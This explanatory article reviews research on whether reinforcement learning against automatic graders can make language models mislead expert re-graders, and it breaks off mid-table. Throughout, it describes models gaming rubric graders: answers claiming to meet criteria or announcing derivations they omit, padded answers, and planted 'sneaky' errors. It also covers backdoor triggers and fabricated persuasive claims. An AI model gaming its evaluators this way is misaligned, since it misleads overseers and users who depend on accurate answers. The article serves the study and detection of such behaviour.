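# Can experts who re-grade AI outputs be misled by reinforcement learning?

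## Why experts re-grade a model's outputs during training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write from large amounts of text. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so a second program usually does the scoring. To check that program, specialists such as doctors or software engineers re-grade a sample of the model's newest answers, and the developers compare the specialists' grades with the automatic scores. This check depends on the specialists being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but training could change the answers in ways that make the wrong ones harder to spot.

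### Training against a score

The language model under training is the policy. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the same question can draw many different answers from it. In each training step the software collects several answers to one question, and a grader (the automatic scorer, usually another language model) gives each answer a reward. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm that then compares every answer with the others in its group:

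advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so their advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The software adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the fourth answer more probable and the other three less probable. A run repeats this step hundreds of times, and developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, along the way.

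In this calculation, only the reward can reflect whether an answer is true. GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders.

### Rubrics in place of an answer key

When a math problem has one right answer, a few lines of code can grade the policy's final answer against an answer key. A set of tests can grade a computer program. Other tasks have no such automatic check, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives medical advice and the explanation of a research area as examples. Two sound replies to a patient may differ in wording, order and what they leave out, and a dangerous reply may have only one wrong sentence.

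Developers therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight. The grader reads the answer and gives a verdict on every criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of weights)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an early version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a language model, guided by reference answers, draft seven to twenty criteria per question. In one variant, they gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. They also observed that an answer key is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

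Take a parent who asks how long a child with chickenpox should stay home from school. The policy answers: "Keep your child at home until every blister has crusted over, usually about five days after the rash begins. A cool bath can ease the itching." An invented rubric with those weights might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to wait until all blisters have crusted | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
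| Warns against contact with pregnant women and people with weak immunity | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a way to relieve itching | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 2.0 and the products to 1.3, so R = 0.65. If the policy adds the missing warning, the reward rises to 1.0. If it instead adds the false claim that antibiotics will clear the infection (a virus causes chickenpox), the reward stays at 0.65, because no criterion mentions antibiotics. A rubric can penalize a mistake only if its writer thought of it or the grader can recognize misinformation in general. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed rewarded answers for including particular content, while 8.6% went to checks on truth or unwanted content.

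The verdicts can also be wrong. A grader might credit the second criterion to an answer that mentions pregnancy in passing and warns nobody.

### Why a tested grader goes out of date

Before training, developers can test a grader on outputs that people have already judged. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes one such test, whose construction is fairly typical of careful work. Professional annotators marked whether a fixed output met each criterion in its rubric. Only teams that had exceeded 90% accuracy in a pilot took part, and disagreements went back for a second review. The resulting verdicts are gold labels, meaning that people who use them to evaluate a grader treat them as the truth.

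The collection stays the same while the policy changes. A grader might wrongly credit any answer that opens with a confident summary. If three outputs in a thousand open this way, the flaw barely lowers the grader's accuracy on the test. During training, however, an answer with such an opening scores above its group's average and becomes more probable. After a few hundred steps, most answers may open this way, and the same grader would then make the mistake often.

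*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes preliminary experiments in which agents learned to exploit a grader that stayed frozen during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) proposed countering this by collecting human labels on the current policy's outputs throughout training and retraining the grader on them. More recent figures from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) suggest how quickly a grader can become outdated. Its graders, which learned from people's choices between chatbot replies, picked the preferred reply in later batches of data only about 55–60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. One grader that had trained on the newest batch picked the preferred reply in that batch 74% of the time.

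Grader errors can be measured more cleanly in formal mathematics, where truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, can be slow, so in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained faster graders to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. They used the predictions as rewards wherever Lean had not finished in time, and kept the graders fixed while the policy trained. They then compared the graders' results with Lean's on all the outputs from three points in the run. The share of invalid proofs that one grader accepted rose from 37.0% at step 25 to 74.1% at step 250. For a two-stage grader, which accepted a proof only if two models both approved it, the share rose from 17.8% to 28.9%. The weakest of the three graders accepted nearly everything by the end,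 and a policy trained with its help for about 170 steps solved fewer test problems on the first try than it had before training (48.4% against 53.8%).

Some of that rise may have come from the policy getting better at proofs rather than learning to mislead the grader. A better policy solves the easy problems, and the proofs it still gets wrong may have flaws that are harder to see. Whatever the cause, the grader's error rate from step 25 was badly out of date by step 250.

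The decline does not always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a grader's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, which the experimenters tracked with an answer key over 25,600 outputs per run. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, both found that a grader's performance on a fixed set of outputs was a poor guide to how it would perform in training. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for automatic graders come from such fixed sets.

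### Checking the grader on current outputs

The natural response is on-policy validation, in which developers draw fresh outputs from the current checkpoint and ask an expert to re-grade them, preferably without seeing the automatic scores or knowing which checkpoint produced each output. They then compare the expert's verdicts with the automatic grader's. If the automatic grader accepts many outputs that the expert rejects, developers can fix the rubric, replace the grader or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

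Practice varies. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind audit of 100 science questions, each with an answer from the untrained model and one from the trained policy, shown in random order. The human annotator preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 questions and the untrained model's on 6. Excluding ties and unsure cases, the annotator and the rubric-based grader agreed on 69 of the remaining 72 pairs. This agreement is strong, but the annotator could see the reference answer and the rubric's headings, which may have steered both judges towards the same features. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes regular audits throughout training, because a changing policy may learn shortcuts that earlier screening missed.

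Other papers make this check only partly or not at all. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their reference graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, but the graded outputs came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They acknowledge that this is better evidence of the graders' general competence than of their accuracy on the model being trained. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) does not yet include a comparison with human graders, and for that reason does not treat its grader's reliability as settled.

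### Three rewards and two measures

A set of distinctions from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) helps to say what such a comparison measures. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they report that training made human evaluators err more often, they separate three rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

True correctness, which they write R*, is what developers want, such as medically correct advice about chickenpox. Human rating, R^human, is a person's judgment of the answer, typically from a single rater with limited time. The training reward, R^train, is an automatic score that replaces human rating because asking people at every step would cost too much. In their account, R^train is usually a model fitted to human judgments, so it inherits human weaknesses. A rubric grader is less closely tied to human ratings, and how many of those weaknesses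 it shares is an empirical question.

An expert re-grader does not fit neatly into this scheme. Wen and colleagues say that true correctness, R*, typically comes from experts without a time limit, often several of them together. A specialist who must grade a queue of outputs before the next checkpoint has that expertise but works under the time pressure associated with R^human. Developers record the specialist's verdict as R*, though the working conditions may make it R^human.

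How much this matters shows up in the counts. Suppose a checkpoint writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong, and the grader and an expert each accept or reject every one. The figures are invented:

| | Both accept | Only the grader accepts | Only the expert accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 40 |

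Agreement is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. Here they both accept 64 answers and both reject 23, so agreement is 87%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. The grader accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a rate of 40%, and the expert accepts 12, a rate of 30%. (Some published "false positive" figures divide by all verdicts instead, as in the table where Mahmoud and colleagues compare candidate graders. By that reckoning the grader here would score 16%.)

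Developers do not have the two rows. If they could sort the answers into correct and wrong, they would need neither judge. They have only the column totals, and if they take the expert's verdicts as gold labels, they treat the 31 answers that the expert rejected as the wrong ones. The grader accepted 8 of those, so its false positive rate appears to be 26% when it is really 40%. Developers also count the ten wrong answers that both judges accepted as correct answers that the grader was right to accept.

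### The expert as the truth

Wen and colleagues observe that much research on language models uses human evaluation as its ground truth in practice. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, used human labels to test several automatic graders. People graded 100 answers to factual questions from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Most of the automatic graders agreed with the human labels more often on the later answers, and agreement for the one in use reached 95%. The paper concludes that the policy's gains did not come from reward hacking, in which a score rises without the work getting better.

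This is reasonable for short factual answers, since a person can look up who wrote a novel, however polished the answer is. It is much less reliable as a general rule. Agreement would also rise if the newer answers had begun to mislead both the person and the grader, and a long treatment plan or research report has no single fact that a person can check to decide whether it is right.

Yang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they used a stronger language model, rather than an expert, as the gold judge. On medical questions from outside the training data, their grader's score kept rising to 72%, while the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. They argue that a gold judge with a constant bias could not produce this divergence, but concede that the two curves alone cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. On-policy validation with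 human experts also assumes that their verdicts can be treated as the truth from the first checkpoint to the last.

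## The difference between a misled expert and a mistaken one

If an expert re-grades outputs from two checkpoints and makes more mistakes on the later one, that alone does not show that the policy has learned to mislead experts. The expert may have been tired that week, or the policy may have stopped making the mistakes that are easy to catch. Developers need to know the cause, because a second reader helps against tiredness but does little against an error that every reader finds convincing.

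### Four sources of expert error

A pharmacist who re-grades answers about drug doses may occasionally skip a line and accept a dose ten times too high. Such slips are random, so other graders will rarely make the same one. If three pharmacists each independently miss 10% of wrong answers, their majority vote misses only 2.8%.

Voting does not remove a fixed bias that readers share, because readers who all like long answers will tend to accept the same long wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in human ratings. Biases can also depend on the circumstances. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of raters' inconsistency depends on the framing and content of the question, so averaging many ratings may not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers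 distortions caused by changes in the rater's state during the work.

A biased expert makes mistakes even before training, but training can exploit the bias and cause more. Suppose an expert accepts 50% of long wrong answers and 20% of short wrong answers. If half of the wrong answers are long before training, the expert's false positive rate is 35%. If training makes all of them long, the rate rises to 50%, although the expert's bias has not changed. The original 35% is ordinary error, and the 15-point increase is how much training misled the expert.

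Experts also make mistakes about outputs that are correct but hard to follow. The pharmacist might reject a correct dose because the calculation uses unexplained abbreviations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training for correctness alone can make solutions harder to judge. Rejecting correct answers raises the expert's overall error rate but not the false positive rate, so the two kinds of mistake should be counted separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with AI overseers instead of human ones. When the overseers saw a more detailed record of the steps behind a piece of work, they still caught over 99% of the planted errors, but the rate at which they wrongly rejected correct work rose by 21 percentage points.

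Here, an expert is misled when they accept wrong outputs more often because training changed how those outputs look. For example, an answer might still give a dose ten times too high, but after training it includes a tidy calculation and names a guideline. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests that training can cause this kind of change in language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading forms became more common in a marketplace test. Neither figure measures human error rates, though, and raters can be happier with vaguer answers without accepting more false ones.

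### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call the effect they set out to measure "unintended sophistry". "Unintended" means that the developers did not intend it, and implies nothing about the policy's goals. To qualify, the effect must arise from an ordinary reward, ordinary training examples and ordinary prompts, none of them designed to produce bad behavior. The outputs must also mislead real people, not just an automatic grader. Wen and colleagues give the example of a boat in a video game that learned to collect reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Nobody intended this behavior, but it does not meet the second condition because anyone watching would see that it was not good play.

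Intended sophistry is misleading behavior that researchers deliberately induce in a model to study it. They may prompt a model to deceive people subtly, or train it to write insecure code whenever a certain trigger appears. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, trained a "sneaky" model on school math problems by telling it to introduce a subtle flaw and rewarding it for wrong solutions that a smaller model rated convincing.

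Experiments like these can show that a policy is able to produce convincing errors, but not how often ordinary training leads to them. A defense that works in these experiments may also fail elsewhere. For example, earlier researchers used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect bad programs written by a model with a planted trigger. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried their own version on the policy they had trained by RLHF, and it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a planted trigger leaves a distinct internal trace, while a policy that has come to produce convincing errors may process them much as it processes its correct answers.

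The boundary between the two kinds depends on what counts as ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that Wen and colleagues' own question-answering experiment is closer to intended sophistry. The automatic grader never saw the passage the questions were about, so it could reward answers for being plausible but hardly for being correct. Whether the sophistry counts as intended makes no difference to an expert judging the outputs, but it matters to developers who want to know whether their own training runs are likely to have the same effect.

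### How a better model can raise the false positive rate

Even a large rise in an expert's false positive rate can have an innocent cause. Suppose a policy writes 100 outputs and 60 are wrong. Forty of these have obvious errors, of which the expert accepts 10%, and twenty have subtle errors, of which the expert accepts 60%. Training then fixes 30 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. The figures are invented:

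| | Wrong before training | Expert accepts | Wrong after training | Expert accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 16 | 30 | 13 |

The false positive rate rose from 27% (16/60) to 43% (13/30), but the policy now answers 70 questions correctly instead of 40, and the expert accepts 13 wrong outputs instead of 16. If the expert also accepts every correct output, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 29% to 16%. A developer who took the higher false positive rate as a sign of deception might go back to the earlier checkpoint, which gives twice as many wrong answers.

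The rate rises because it is an average over the wrong outputs, and the mix has changed. If s is the share of wrong outputs whose errors are subtle, then:

false positive rate = 0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s = 0.10 + 0.50 × s

Training moved s from one third to two thirds. Changing the mix of errors cannot raise the average above 60%, the rate for subtle errors, so a rate of 70% in this example would need another explanation. Real errors come in more than two sizes, and experts detect larger ones more often. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts detected 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

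Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test misclassifies people near the diagnostic cut-off most often, so its measured accuracy depends on how many such people are in the sample. They imagine a pregnancy test that performs well at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or very likely not. The same test would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. Both results would be right for the people tested, and the difference between them would not mean that the test had changed.

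We can correct the re-grading example by comparing only the questions that the policy answered wrongly both before and after training. There are 30 such questions, ten with obvious errors and twenty with subtle ones. The expert accepted 1 + 12 = 13 of the wrong answers before training and 13 after it. The rate is 43% both times, so the apparent decline in the expert's judgment disappears. Wen and colleagues restricted their false positive rates to such questions.

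*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimizing research done by AI for human approval will leave its errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. But real improvement can also cause this concentration. In the example, the share of errors that were subtle doubled even though training added no subtle errors. Concentration is evidence that experts are being misled only if wrong answers to the same questions have become harder to reject.

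### What a sound comparison needs

A study needs gold labels from a source other than the raters, because experts judged against their own verdicts have a false positive rate of zero by definition. The labels can come from hidden tests, an answer key, or specialists who work without a time limit and take no part in the grading.

The study also needs outputs for the same questions from before and after training, because a 40% false positive rate at the last checkpoint might be a bias that existed before training. With both sets, the researchers can pick out the questions that the policy got wrong both times.

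The raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an output, since they may trust a newer model more. Hiding the labels does not help if everyone grades the old outputs in March and the new ones in April. Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot study in which ten people judged solutions in the order of the training rounds over about a month. Accuracy on the sneaky model's solutions fell in later rounds, but the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Mixing old and new outputs at random within each session spreads the effects of learning and fatigue over both.

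Even when the questions are matched, one difference remains, because the evidence an expert needs before marking an output wrong can change with the share of wrong outputs in the queue. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues review experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In some experiments, the share of targets that people missed rose from about 10% to 30–40% when targets became rare, mainly because people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport screeners.

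An expert who meets fewer wrong outputs as the policy improves might likewise become slower to reject. The parallel is loose, because in several of the experiments the effect appeared only when people learned whether each answer had been right, and re-graders often never find out. In some tasks without such feedback, people began to count more borderline cases as targets, and a re-grader who did the same would reject more borderline outputs. Since the effect could go either way, a study should hold the share of wrong outputs constant. Kirchner and colleagues did this in their main experiment by giving each person a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint.

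Finally, researchers should measure each rater's effort, such as the minutes spent and the number of checks run. If raters spend less time on the newer outputs, even with the order mixed and the labels hidden, something about those outputs is probably making them stop early. They may still be misled, but requiring certain checks might solve the problem. If effort stays the same and the false positive rate still rises, the usual checks have become less effective.

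The study must also record the experts' final grades, because developers would use those. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with planted errors than with correct AI ratings, but they rarely revised their own ratings. A study that measured only such experts' doubt would overstate how well their final grades work as a safeguard.

### When training only removes the warning signs

One case remains difficult even with these controls. In one of Wen and colleagues' programming problems, a cinema clerk sells 25-ruble tickets and starts with no change. The program must determine whether the clerk can give everyone in line the right change. Before training, the model wrote a program that looked two places back in the line without checking that anyone stood there. Evaluators easily caught this because they often look for such mistakes first. After training, the model's program made the check but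 was still wrong. It passed all five of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator accepted it.

If training had only removed the careless slip, without adding anything persuasive, it would seem odd to say that the policy misled anyone. The slip was a real defect, and a colleague who stops making careless mistakes is not deceiving the people who used to rely on those mistakes as a warning.

But the effect on the expert's verdicts can be large. Among the 30 questions that the policy got wrong both times, ten of the first outputs had an obvious error. If those ten also had subtle errors, and further training removes only the obvious ones, then all 30 outputs are left with only subtle errors. The expert accepts 60% of them, which is 18 instead of 13. Matching cannot cancel this rise, because the same questions are wrong before and after. Developers who use the expert's verdicts as gold labels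 will record five more wrong answers as correct.

The expert has been misled under the definition used here, which concerns what training did to the link between the expert's verdict and the truth and doesn't require a persuasive or deceitful policy. Because the definition is this broad, a rise in the matched false positive rate is not enough to establish that a policy has learned to persuade. To separate persuasion from the loss of warning signs, researchers could repair only the careless slips in the older outputs, then give blinded experts the original, repaired and newer outputs. If the experts accept the repaired outputs as often as the newer ones, the loss of warning signs is enough to explain the rise.

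Measuring how wrong each output is would also help. In one of Wen and colleagues' pairs, the untrained model's program passed none of the dataset's tests and the trained policy's program passed 26.8%, so the trained policy's program may have been harder to reject partly because it was less wrong. In another pair, the untrained model's program was less wrong, passing 58.1% of the tests compared with 32.6% for the trained policy's. Evaluators could see that the untrained model's program had missed a condition because its structure was clear. They struggled to follow the tangled logic of the trained policy's program and relied on three tests of their own, all of which it passed.

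## How errors that fool a grader can come to fool an expert

Because the automatic grader supplies the reward, training can make experts err more often only indirectly, through errors that first earned reward from the grader. The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. The grader accepts some wrong answers.
2. Training makes those answers more common.
3. Experts tend to miss some of the same errors.
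4. The conditions in which experts grade do not bring those errors to light.

If all four hold for the same errors, later checkpoints will contain more hidden errors, which the grader and the expert both usually miss under the conditions of grading. But training might instead spread errors that only the grader misses. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of wrong answer and rejects every other kind. Some answers merely announce that they are correct, and an expert accepts 5% of these. Others leave out half of a two-part warning, and the expert accepts 60% of them. The expert also accepts 10% of the remaining wrong answers. With these invented figures, 100 wrong answers might look like this:

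| | Announce they are correct | Leave out half a warning | Other errors | Grader's false positive rate | Expert's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% | 14.5% |
| After, if announcements spread | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 12% |
| After, if omissions spread | 10 | 60 | 30 | 70% | 39.5% |

The grader becomes less reliable by the same amount in both cases, while the expert becomes slightly more reliable in one and much less reliable in the other. The grader gives the same reward for an announcement as for an omission, so the reward does not distinguish between the two cases. Evidence that a policy exploits its grader therefore supports only the first two premises.

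### Undeserved credit under weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for those two. They trained the same small language model on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run). For reference, they used a panel of three more capable models not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

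Every 25 training steps, they listed the rubric criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check. They then worked out how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the grader starts crediting five equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects two of them, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only new credit so that it reflects what the policy has recently gained from training.

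| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak grader does not seem to be limited to small policies. When the researchers repeated the medical run with models two and four times as large, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

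The scores suggest that slowing improvement was not the only reason the rate rose. Slower improvement can raise the rate by itself, because undeserved credit then makes up a larger share of new credit. But in the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising. The policy also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With the strong grader, it kept its gain.

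All these verdicts came from language models. Human experts took part only in a separate comparison, on answers from older models. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' with a macro-F1 of about 80, a score that averages accuracy on passes and on fails, with 100 being perfect. The strong training grader also scored about 80, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an expert, but when it disagrees with the strong grader, these scores don't show which one an expert would agree with.

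The exploitation rate counts an error only if all three panel models catch it. If even one model misses the error, the new credit counts as deserved. Errors that fool a strong judge are also the most likely to fool a specialist, so the rate probably leaves out many of the errors that matter most to whether experts can be misled.

### When the rubric itself rewards worse answers

A grader can also apply a rubric accurately and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

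The judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Most of the weight in these rubrics was for including particular content, so a longer answer had more chances to earn credit and lost little for the false claims it added.

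The instructions may explain part of the contrast's size, because they told the judges without a rubric to count false claims and mark down padding, which an ordinary reader might do less strictly. On HealthBench questions the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own questions. Still, the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal came from what the judges were shown and not from differences in their ability.

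### How training finds a weakness

A grader's weakness does no harm if the policy never produces an answer that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues estimate the risk from how often the policy already writes an exploiting phrase, such as a claim that "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer, and how often the grader accepts answers containing it. If 4% of answers contain the phrase and the grader accepts 10% of those, one answer in 250 receives an undeserved reward. In their experiments, that meant about one such reward per training step, or 300 over a run. It had taken roughly that many for a policy to exploit a deliberately flawed grader. For another grader, they expected fewer than 0.17 such rewards per step, so they did not run the training.

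Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in the reward to see which ones a policy would find. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one of four features (particular words, blessing phrases, praise for itself or a fixed layout), and tested each feature on two tasks, instruction following and health advice. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, it didn't find the weakness during the run.

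The policy began to exploit some features by step 68 and others only around step 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if it had accompanied good answers early in training. On the instruction-following task, for example, the policy was exploiting the favored words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, by about step 116. It didn't begin to exploit self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, until around step 478.

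Six runs of one small model cannot establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, it should worry anyone who relies on expert re-grading. Training would first spread the features that usually go with good work, and an expert may have learned to trust those features because they usually go with good work.

### Answers that claimed to meet the rubric

How a policy is prepared for reinforcement learning also affects what it exploits. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of preparation. In one, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximize its score. In the other, called on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both policies then went through the same reinforcement learning on science questions.

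After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers for references to the rubric or claims about their own quality. On a question that required a derivation in statistical physics, the first policy's answer described a derivation without giving one. It also included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks, and gave 0.648 to the second policy's answer, which contained actual formulas.

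The researchers then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with new instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims of correctness. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The grader could evidently have detected the missing content the first time, but its original instructions did not require it to check.

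Once such claims earn full marks, they are hard to train away. In 41.2% of the first policy's groups, all eight answers to a question received full credit. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so in those groups the rubric score did not reward a real derivation over an answer that only announced one.

The problem persisted in a separate run whose preparation left out the instruction to maximize the score. The policy began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a numerical example and discuss performance, and the grader gave it 30 out of 30. Stricter marking lowered the policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

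### Why many exploits would not fool an expert

The main objection to extending this argument from graders to experts is that many known exploits are too crude to fool an expert. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that short replies containing no solution often get credit from language-model judges, but no physicist would accept an announcement of a derivation in place of the derivation itself. If an exploit makes the output absurd to a person, on-policy validation works as intended: the grader accepts the output, the expert rejects it, and the developers discover the fault.

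Even training a model to persuade does not necessarily make its falsehoods subtler. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases, rewarding them for how far they raised a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Against a skeptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. But a fixed checkpoint of the prosecutor model, when shown these claims, recognized the later fabrications more easily than the earlier ones. Since the juror and the checker were both models, the experiment does not show how people would have responded.

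People can also agree on whether an exploit is present when they know what to look for. Five of the researchers who planted biases in a grader independently labeled 120 answers without knowing the training step or the reward. On average, two of them gave the same label 85% of the time. But they worked from a definition of the planted feature and judged whether it appeared, not whether the answer was correct. An expert re-grader has no such definition for an undiscovered exploit.

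The objection is strongest at the start of a project and may weaken as developers correct the grader. If they correct it whenever an expert catches an exploit, the obvious exploits will stop earning reward, and the errors that still earn it will increasingly be ones that experts did not catch. How far this happens depends on whether the policy can easily produce such errors and whether honest improvement is easier.

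### A test with human judges

Kirchner and colleagues provided some early evidence on whether people miss the errors that an automatic grader misses. They asked whether training a large model to satisfy a much smaller one would make the large model's solutions easier to check, which they call improving legibility. They used grade-school math problems, so they could check every final answer against a key.

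In each training round, the small model, the verifier, first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The large model, the solver, then earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from these solutions, including those that had fooled the previous one, and the solver's training started over against the new verifier.

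Sneaky solutions from early rounds were often ridiculous. One discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses were left. Later solutions had smaller flaws in otherwise sensible reasoning. One, for a problem about painting an apartment, divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the amount of paint to buy from three gallons to four, and each roommate's share from $75 to $100.

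In the main human experiment, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. As the rounds progressed, they judged helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. Training a solver to convince a small model also made its solutions clearer to people, which surprised the researchers.

The evidence that errors transfer in the same way is weaker. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, as it would if errors that fooled the verifier were becoming harder for people to catch. But this result comes from the ten-person pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed because of the order in which people saw the solutions. At the end, participants still caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions. The solver had also been rewarded for being wrong, which no developer would do on purpose.

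In one variant closer to ordinary training, the solver had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. Human accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. This is some evidence against easy transfer, but it came from the same pilot, and it compared the solvers at the end of each round only with each other, not with the solver before training.

In a separate finding from the main experiment, people became slower and less accurate at judging solutions when the researchers rewarded the model only for correct final answers. The solutions had grown longer, tackled each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The reward came from checking the final answer, so there was no fallible verifier to exploit. Outputs can therefore become harder to judge even when the reward is accurate, but a fall in overall accuracy does not show that people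 accepted more wrong solutions.

The participants were paid contractors judging school arithmetic under time limits, so none of these results directly measures expert error. Newer human tests are scarce. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, from later in 2024, comes closest to testing ordinary training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the verifier method by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form, but leaves human evaluation to future work.

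### Which of the grader's mistakes an expert might share

Without direct tests on experts, the best available guide to how they might be misled is the kind of mistake graders make. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause and found three types. The examples and the last column below are inference; the study did not test whether experts make these mistakes.

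| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | Invented example from advice on chickenpox | Would an expert share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
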